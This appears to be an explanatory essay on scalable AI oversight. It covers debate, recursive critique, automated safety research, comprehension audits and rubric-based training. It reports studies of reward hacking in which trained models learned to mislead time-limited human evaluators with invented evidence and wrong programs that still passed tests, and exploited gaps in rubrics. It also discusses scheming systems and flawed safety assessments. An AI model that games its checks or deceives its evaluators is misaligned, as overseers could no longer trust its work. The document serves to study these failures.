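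Unlike GPT-3, current models can read an entire novel at once, so they don't need this method to summarise a book. But a supervisor may still need something like it for a research programme that produces more papers than anyone can read. In the book experiment, somebody could read the whole book to find what the summaries had left out, but nobody could read all of the programme's papers to do the same.

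### An opponent who mentions the passport

Debate gives each debater a reason to point out what the other has omitted. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one wins only if the other loses. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

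In their example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop when the judge feels sure, because a judge who had forgotten about the passport might have felt sure of Bali straight away.

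Once Alice has mentioned the passport, the judge only has to assess the omission, not notice it. Debate can also help the judge assess the quality of a whole output. If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, Alice has to open with the best one, because otherwise Bob would win by naming a better one. The judge never needs to see a full list. In the two-component example, Bob could answer the bed-alarm plan with the complete bathroom plan, even though no single change to the bed-alarm plan improves it.

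For this to work, Bob has to know about the better plan. Irving and colleagues note that the debaters must be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. The easiest way to match them is to have the same model play both sides, but then both sides probably overlook the same things. If neither thinks of bathrooms, the judge can confidently choose the bed alarms without seeing any sign in the debate that something was missed.

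The judge must be able to tell which plan is worth more. This is a lot to ask, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed about good papers. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and can show why, for instance that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. They acknowledge that debate becomes useless if this argument always wins.

### From one small check to a large total

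Debate can sometimes settle a question about a very large whole with a single small check. Irving and colleagues use prime numbers as an example. Suppose that Alice claims there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6:

1. Alice has to say how many are in each half. She claims 4 from 1 to 8, which is right, and 3 from 9 to 16, which is one too many.
2. Bob challenges the upper half, so Alice has to divide it again. She claims 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16.
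3. Bob challenges the range from 13 to 16. Alice claims 1 prime in 13 and 14, and 1 in 15 and 16.
4. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime.
5. The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only has to add small numbers and test one of them. Even for all the numbers up to a million, about 20 splits would be enough. If Alice had given the right total at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to pursue.

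This works because the total is the sum of its parts. Irving and colleagues say that the procedure works perfectly when the considerations combine through a simple operation such as addition, but that it may not give the right answer in general. Many judgements combine several weak pieces of evidence, and following one line of argument may give the judge a poor idea of their combined strength. The researchers suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments difficult to judge.

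Forecasts have a further problem. To check a forecast, the debaters could divide the period in half repeatedly until they disagree about a single step. But when chance affects every step, a dishonest debater can choose a series of events that are each plausible but very unlikely to happen together. Suppose that each month there is a 90 percent chance that the nurses keep up their night rounds, provided that they have kept them up so far. Alice forecasts that they will do so for two years. Bob can't point to an implausible month, but the chance that the rounds last all 24 months is

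0.9²⁴ ≈ 8 percent.

Bob could present another plausible series of events in which the rounds stop, but he could do the same to discredit a reasonable forecast. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the whole image, and the judge was an image classifier that received only the pixels they revealed. The programs took turns revealing six pixels in all, one to support the right digit and the other to support a wrong one. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time from six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time after a debate.

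The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so the honest one could never show that an area was blank. The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The researchers think the rule was probably responsible, since a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke proves that the digit is something else. A debate between AI critics could have a similar weakness if the critics could only quote from a plan and had no accepted way to show what it lacks.

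Later experiments on natural-language debate have had mixed results. The work on self-critiquing described below cites promising findings on questions about long stories, but limited benefits in a study of a wider range of reasoning tasks.

### Criticising a criticism

In debate, the judge has to follow the argument. Recursive self-critiquing aims to make judging easier by having people assess criticisms of criticisms. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, suggest that criticising a criticism is easier than criticising the original work, and that each further level is easier still. They compare this to a manager reviewing a subordinate's assessment instead of checking every detail.

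In the first round of the experiments, a critic receives a question and two answers, writes an assessment and gives their own answer. In the second round, another critic sees two of these assessments as well as the original answers. In the third round, the critic also sees two second-round assessments. A critic can agree with one side, both or neither.

When 32 people did all the work themselves, accuracy rose in every round. On school mathematics questions, it rose from 66 percent for a first answer to 83, 91 and 94 percent over three rounds of critique. Reaching the third round takes about as much work as seven separate answers, so the researchers also compared it with majority votes that needed similar effort. A vote among three second-round critics was right 91.2 percent of the time and a third-round critic 93.8 percent, a difference of fewer than two of the 64 questions.

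The researchers then had people judge the work of two AI models on harder questions in mathematics and English. The models answered these more accurately than the people did. These were the people's scores:

| Test and model | People unaided | Judging two AI answers | Judging two AI criticisms | Judging two criticisms of criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
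| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did much better with the AI's work in front of them than alone. This could partly be deference, because the model was usually the better test-taker. But people also did slightly better than the AI's previous round in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so they were probably adding some judgement. In three of the four settings, accuracy fell by one to three questions from the second round to the third. These falls may be chance, but the results don't show that people keep benefiting from more rounds.

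Wen and colleagues ran an experiment without people that gives a better idea of what happens when every early answer is wrong. They had two small models criticise their own work. When both first answers were right, the third-round critic was right 93 percent of the time for Gemma 2 9B and 99 percent for Qwen2.5 14B. When both were wrong, those figures fell to 2.7 and 1.3 percent. Gemma recovered from two wrong answers more often in the first round (13.6 percent) than in the third, so the extra rounds seem to have reinforced its mistakes.

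Larger models might recover more often, and the researchers don't report the same breakdown for people. The figures also come only from questions the models found difficult. A later critic can still have a new idea, since every critic sees the original question. But each round adds more text about the earlier answers, which probably draws attention away from anything those answers all left out.

The human experiments used multiple-choice questions, so the right answer was always among the listed options, and a critic who rejected both earlier answers could choose from the rest. The hospital plan has no such list. If the plan and every criticism of it cover only beds, a critic in the third round has to think of bathrooms without help from the previous rounds.

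### When every paper is sound

People can judge every part of a body of research correctly and still combine those judgements badly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this point to a plan in which AI systems do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both this paper and the original debate proposal.

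Under this plan, each generation of AI systems helps people write an overall safety assessment of the next one. In it, they estimate the probability that the next system isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new system and use it to help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI system involved tries to sabotage it.

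Bowkis and colleagues start their argument by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, though some fuzzy tasks are still easy for people, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.

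Safety research involves many hard fuzzy tasks, because developers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it causes harm. They have to measure something else, such as its answers on honesty tests, and use the results to judge how it would behave in the real world. Tasks that look crisp can also require judgement. A system that searches another model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the results. Choosing research directions and judging whether the research is broad enough is another hard fuzzy task, similar to the question of strategy in the hospital plan.

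Decomposition doesn't remove the need for judgement. One subtask in a safety assessment might be to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to the next model, and a mistake there could invalidate the whole assessment. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts may well disagree about one like this. They still consider decomposition useful if people can judge the subtasks more reliably than the whole task, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in safety research.

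Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. AI systems may make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, use arguments that people can't follow and produce far more papers than reviewers can read carefully. In many fields, repeated testing eventually exposes errors, but developers who rely on an overoptimistic assessment could deploy a dangerous system before they discover the mistake. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but evidence can be combined badly however capable the AI systems are.

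The researchers give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but they may all fail together if they assume the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave. The reviewers of the individual papers may not have made any mistakes, because each paper could be correct about its own results and honest about its uncertainty.

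An invented example shows how large the error can be. Before testing, a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Developers run ten tests, all of which rely on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false. If the assumption is true, a safe system passes every test and an unsafe one passes each test half of the time. If it is false, every system passes every test.

With even prior odds, and since a safe system always passes,

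P(unsafe, given ten passes) = p / (p + 1),

where p is the chance that an unsafe system passes all ten tests. There are two ways for this to happen. Either the assumption is false, or it is true and the system gets lucky ten times:

p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.2008,

and the chance that the system is unsafe is 0.2008/1.2008 ≈ 16.7 percent.

A developer who treats the tests as independent would instead calculate that an unsafe system passes any one test with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Raising this to the tenth power gives p ≈ 0.006, and so a 0.6 percent chance that the system is unsafe. The developer has the right figure for every test but underestimates the final risk by a factor of almost 28.

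| Tests passed | Chance the system is unsafe | Same figure if the developer assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 18.4% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 0.004% |

More tests of the same kind hardly help after the first few, because they can't reveal that the assumption is false. One extra test that doesn't rely on the assumption, and that an unsafe system passes half of the time, would cut the risk from 16.7 to 9.1 percent. Investigating the assumption could help even more. If doing so reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20 to 2 percent, ten passes would leave a risk of about 2 percent.

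### Finding the shared assumption

The calculation is easy because the example gives the shared assumption and its probability. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers will recognise some connections, such as two papers that use the same technique, but not others. Copies of one model may have written the papers, human reviewers may share a bias, and researchers may have learned the same methods.

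Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal the problem. Suppose two papers each have an independent 50% chance of being right, and a third is right exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Knowing whether one paper is right doesn't help predict whether either of the others is, but anyone who knows about two of them can work out the third. Connections between papers can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at the same time.

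Engineers who write safety cases already have tools for connected evidence. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one claim depends on others. In the ten-test example, the diagram would include the shared assumption, with an arrow to each test, and the calculation would give 16.7 percent. But if whoever draws the diagram leaves the assumption out, as with the shortened fault tree, the calculation will give a falsely reassuring 0.6 percent.

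Relying on a few key papers would make the connections simpler, but people would have to trust whoever chose them. If an AI system chooses them, its judgement of which papers are important matters as much as the papers.

Developers could also train AI systems on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a system could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing better ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training is only as good as the existing tests. People would also need to recognise a good test to find out whether the system had learned to design one, which was the original difficulty.

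### Can people divide every problem?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader case against this approach in 2022. He argued that a general method for supervising AI would have to divide almost any problem into parts, including the subproblems that come out of each division. If nobody can divide one of these, the method may fail. He accepts that people can divide many problems. An assembly line does this for manufacturing, and a competitive market does it when many firms sell interchangeable products. He is also more hopeful about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world.

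The number of subproblems makes this demanding. If people could divide each one with 99 percent probability, and the successes were independent, the chance of dividing all 200 would be

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent.

Successful large organisations don't settle whether decomposition works, because they can let one person spend a month on a task that needs it. For decomposition to work as intended, the group must succeed even though everyone has only a small task. Many proposals use AI systems that imitate people in these small roles, so the systems may also inherit the problems of human organisations.

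This is a stronger objection to solving problems by decomposition than to judging solutions that way. If 199 parts of a research plan are easy to check and one is not, an evaluator can spend a month on the hard one. That could still take much less effort than judging the whole plan unaided. The objection is more serious if the difficulty is how the parts fit together, as in the two-component example, because the evaluator would then have to spend the month judging the whole plan.

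A related difficulty is that a dishonest debater may divide an argument into so many parts that an honest opponent knows it must contain a flaw but can't find it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to address this. One AI system divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The honest side can then succeed without much more computation than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in those estimates.

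This partly answers Wentworth, because it allows for uncertainty about the parts. It doesn't show that every problem has suitable parts, or that debate will reveal a consideration both debaters have missed. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, wrote a year later that existing protocols still lack a satisfactory way to combine connected pieces of evidence.

### Fewer papers, and people who understand them

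Bowkis and colleagues suggest, as future research, that AI systems could regularly condense a large body of research into a few new papers. Another system would read only these papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The condensed version would score higher if the predictions were more accurate. People could then read a manageable number of papers, with fewer connections to account for.

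Condensing research in this way might help expose a shared assumption. If ten papers rely on the same theory, stating it once helps a reader predict all ten conclusions, so the condensed version may state it prominently. A reviewer could then ask whether the theory is true. But the score rewards faithfulness to the original research. A condensed version of ten studies of bed alarms could predict their results perfectly without mentioning bathrooms, much as a book summary can be faithful to the summaries it was built from and still miss the point of the book.

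Even a short and accurate account helps only if people understand it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether people do. They find that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code is growing while people write fewer review comments per line. They also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's research and development work. By Anthropic's definition, a person still supervises and approves this work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person need not understand it.

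In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it, then spend perhaps 90 minutes questioning the people responsible. Those people may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. They have to explain the design, the reasons for important decisions, the results and how the work can fail. They aren't expected to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field understands.

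The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer must pause any release that depends on the work until the people responsible have shown that they understand it. Repeated failures can lead the developer to withdraw earlier releases. A failed audit would give a supervisor a reason to stop even when no critic had found a flaw.

Auditors could check only a sample of the work. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

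1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work fails, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent fails, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues state that this assumes failures are independent. Choosing audits at random across the organisation makes that assumption more reasonable than it was for the ten safety tests, but the auditors may still all share a misunderstanding with the researchers. If there is a 20 percent chance that they do and would pass everything, 17 audits have only about a 79 percent chance of finding a failure, and no number of audits could raise this above 80 percent.

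The proposal also lets different people answer for different parts of the work, because one person is rarely responsible for a whole large project. A team can therefore pass even if nobody in it understands everything. The auditors do ask how the parts fit together, so they might discover that nobody at the hospital had considered whether bed alarms address the injuries that matter most. But they grade how well the team understands its work, not how valuable the work is. A team that could explain exactly why it chose bed alarms would pass, even if bathroom rails would have prevented far more injuries.

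## What happens when a model is trained against local checks?

A critic that works well on ordinary outputs can fail once developers train a policy to satisfy it. Suppose that 100 plans in every 1,000 have a serious fault, and that the critic can detect 80 of these faults but not the other 20. Training removes 75 of the detectable faults and none of the others. The plans are now much better, with 25 serious faults instead of 100, but the critic detects only 5 of the 25. Its detection rate has fallen from 80 to 20 percent, although the critic hasn't changed. A supervisor who relied on the old rate would see the 5 detected faults and estimate that the critic had missed about one more, when it had missed 20.

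So far, the policy has only improved. Training does harm if it also makes faults the critic can't detect more common, either because the policy neglects whatever the critic doesn't check or because it learns to make its faults harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar concern about AI-written safety research.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose that a policy has 10 units of effort for a hospital plan. It divides them between the details, which the critic checks, and the strategy, which the critic doesn't. Accurate details are worth little if the plan studies the wrong question, and a good question is worth little if the study is botched, so

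value = effort on details × effort on strategy.

The critic's score is simply the effort on details.

| | Effort on details (critic's score) | Effort on strategy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Early in training | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Later | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| At the end | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The plan improves at first because the untrained policy handled details poorly. Then it gets worse while the critic's score keeps rising. Unlike the flawed answer keys in Chen and colleagues' experiments, this critic never rewards a mistake; its only flaw is that it doesn't check part of what makes a plan good.

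The loss depends on how the two parts combine. If value were the sum of the two efforts, it would be 10 in every row. The example also assumes that training doesn't make the policy more capable. If training gave the policy 16 units of effort, it could spend 12 on details and 4 on strategy, for a value of 48, higher than any in the table.

### Rewarding only some of the work

Economists met this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the skills in the tests. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the worker does some of each task and doesn't mind risk, the best reward for a little more effort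 on a measured task is

the value of that effort − the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces.

Offering no reward for measured performance can even be best. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose client can measure timeliness but not, say, attention to detail. The job is worthless without attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how that work is divided between the two. Any bonus for timeliness would draw all of the contractor's effort away from the unmeasured task, so the client should pay only the fixed wage.

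The conclusion reverses when the tasks support each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, the employer should reward test scores more generously. Likewise, a critic's score could be a good training signal if improving the details also improved the strategy. When it doesn't, the nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is to use the critic to evaluate the policy but not to train it.

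In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and an AI system's objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute.

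This may be tolerable if the lowest level isn't very bad. But a second theorem gives two conditions under which any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however the system pursues it. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute the objective doesn't mention must be able to fall far enough.

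One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but its objective includes only the first two. Total utility rises at first and then falls, as in the hospital example. Real training stops at some point, though, and a policy may be able to improve what a rubric mentions without making the rest worse. The theorems don't establish how soon the harm appears in practice, or whether ordinary training goes far enough to cause it.

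### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an early test with human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. They trained another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. People without time limits had produced the answer key for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs.

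The researchers tried two rewards for the questions, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and one that imitated the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
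|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but hardly any more of the outputs were correct. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. After training with the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance.

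The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent, but the evaluator caught only the untrained model's error.

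Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people much less often, so the flawed rewards probably caused the deception. MONA would not have prevented it, because each answer is a single step, and the policy can still make that step look better than it is.

The models are now old, and three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. Even before training, evaluators were wrong about more than 40 percent of the answers, so they were poorly equipped to resist a persuasive argument, and they had no critic to help them. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit a weak check, but not that it would teach a model to defeat a much stronger one.

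### Higher scores and worse answers

More recent experiments use AI judges with rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion, which checks the answer against a key. Usually, the model being trained writes several answers to each question, a judge decides which criteria each answer meets, and training makes answers with higher weighted scores more likely.

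A policy can exploit either a judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated

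exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. About 70 percent of the wrongly credited cases were omissions, in which the answer either contained only part of what a criterion required or only implied what the judge credited.

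The stronger judge didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. The three frontier models comparing medical answers preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

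Presence checks, which reward an answer for containing something, may be part of the cause. They carried 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that check whether an answer is true or avoids undesirable content carried 8.6 percent. It is fairly easy to list what an answer should include, but much harder to list every way it could become misleading, bloated or irrelevant. An evaluator can use presence checks to find omissions, but a policy trained on them can learn to include everything. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this explanation rests on correlations. They also ran each training setup only once and used AI judges throughout.

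*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly blames the practice of adding up points across criteria, because many easy points can make up for one important omission. The paper tested this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase.

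Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its coverage score, which measures how many of a case's specific criteria an answer meets, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on general criteria that physicians had written, and that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One such criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. In one case, the trained model wrote more than 2,000 characters before telling the user to call 911. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

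### Where training improved both

In the same work, the results in other fields were very different. The middle column below gives the change in appropriateness, which in medicine is the score on the physicians' criteria. In a separate test, two AI judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric.

| Field | Change in appropriateness | Comparisons won by the untrained model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro / GPT-5.6-luna) |
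|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% / 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% / 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% / 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% / 1.4% |

On writing tasks, all the measures improved. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the policy may have worked the extra material into the text instead of just adding it to the end. On science tasks, the two judges disagreed almost completely, so training can seem to succeed or fail depending on which judge is used.

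Training for chat also seems to help overall, if it stops in time. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, rose from 61.8 percent to a peak of 70.8, then fell to an average of 67.4 late in training. After the peak, the rubric score kept rising while the model's answers became less concise. After training on science rubrics, the same model's average on GPQA Diamond rose from 36.4 to 40.7 percent. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with known answers, so a model can't improve its score by padding its answers.

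Gains on HealthBench are less reassuring because it also scores answers against rubrics. In the medical experiment, the model's HealthBench score rose while its answers got worse by the physicians' general criteria.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also found that the two kinds of measure rose together, in a model trained to rewrite search queries. As the rubric reward increased, independent judges rated the resulting answers higher. The researchers used a rubric only after checking that it ranked rewrites as experts did and tracked human labels of search result quality. A rewritten query is also short, and people can test whether it works, whereas a research plan leaves much more room for padding and weak strategy.

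All these experiments use rubrics, so they give only indirect evidence about critics that write free-form feedback. A free-form critic could complain that an answer is bloated even if nobody had written a criterion for it. But the policy could still learn which flaws the critic tends to miss.

### Updating the checks during training

Developers could add new criteria as the policy finds gaps in the old ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer theoretical support for this, proving that repeated updates can guarantee improvement if the person always chooses the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use. The guarantee also requires that the system not waste resources or change the world too much between updates, and it ends when the most valuable attributes become equally worthwhile.

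In the hospital example, once the policy spends 8 units on details and 2 on strategy, an extra unit of strategy is worth far more than an extra unit of details, so the developer should start rewarding strategy. But this requires an evaluator who notices that strategy is now the problem and can tell good strategy from bad. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed updating rubrics during training as future work but did not test it. *RubricArmor* instead repairs rubrics before training, which could remove known gaps but can't respond to gaps that only show up during training.

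### Holding back some criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out roughly 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the policy could not rely on any one criterion. They measured quality with a stronger judge on separate tests with their own rubrics.

With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the science test peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. Leaving out about half of the criteria at each step reduced the decline to 16.4 points, so most of it remained. In medicine, this dropout raised the late average from 28.2 to 30.1.

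With dropout, the policy still trains on every criterion over many steps. Yang and colleagues show that, on average, dropout doesn't change which answers training favours. It can make a single criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. If developers keep some criteria out of training altogether, they can use them to detect when training is going wrong. The physicians' general criteria served this purpose in the medical experiment, where training would have looked successful on the coverage score alone. This check would become less reliable if developers kept adjusting the training until the results on those criteria looked good too.

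### Adding an overall rating

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the most direct evidence for an overall rating. Its authors kept the same medical criteria but changed how the judge turned them into a reward:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
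| One overall score based on the criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The overall score recovered nearly 40 percent of the lost appropriateness and gave better coverage than the sum. Shorter answers did not help much by themselves. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which resembles FrontierCode's rule that one serious failure cancels the other points. The method applies this rule separately within a few groups of criteria and adds conditions that make a whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. Both methods still left the policy well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

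The judge based its overall score on the rubric, so this doesn't test a completely independent rating. Xia and colleagues come closer by taking a model trained on general human preferences, removing the part of its score that the rubric scores can predict, and rewarding the policy for what remains. They report that in chat, the only field they tested, this worked better than either reward alone or a simple combination of the two.

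A model can also learn to game an overall rating. The 2024 experiment on misleading answers used a general preference model as one of its rewards, and training on it still made evaluators approve more wrong answers. An overall rating helps only as far as the rater can recognise good work, which is least certain for strategy and long-range consequences.

### Reviewing a sample in depth

Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a trained model may be misled just as their evaluators were. Quickly checking more outputs wouldn't solve this. But the people who produced the answer key had no time limit, and their answers showed that the quick approvals were wrong. This supports reviewing a few outputs slowly and carefully, though the study didn't use such reviews to guide training.

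In the dropout experiment, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the one used for training, so the researchers ran it only every 20 steps, which was enough to find the peak score. In the science run, stopping training at the peak would have avoided the whole 21.5-point fall, whereas dropout prevented only about 5 points of it. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the researchers used the same scores to find the peak and to measure the fall.

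The reviews may have to start very early in training. In a repeat of the medical training from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. A review at the end of training would have found the damage, but preventing most of it would have required a much earlier one.

A signal that requires fewer resources could help decide when to review. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the policy was to write certain answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. The difference shrank as the policy learned what the rubric required, then stopped shrinking at about the time the frontier models' rubric scores stopped improving. But this signal depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out.

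A careful reviewer could judge a plan's overall quality. For the hospital plan, that might mean giving an experienced trial designer a week and access to the incident reports. If no expert could judge a plan even with unlimited time, the developer would have no trustworthy measure of quality and couldn't tell when to stop training.
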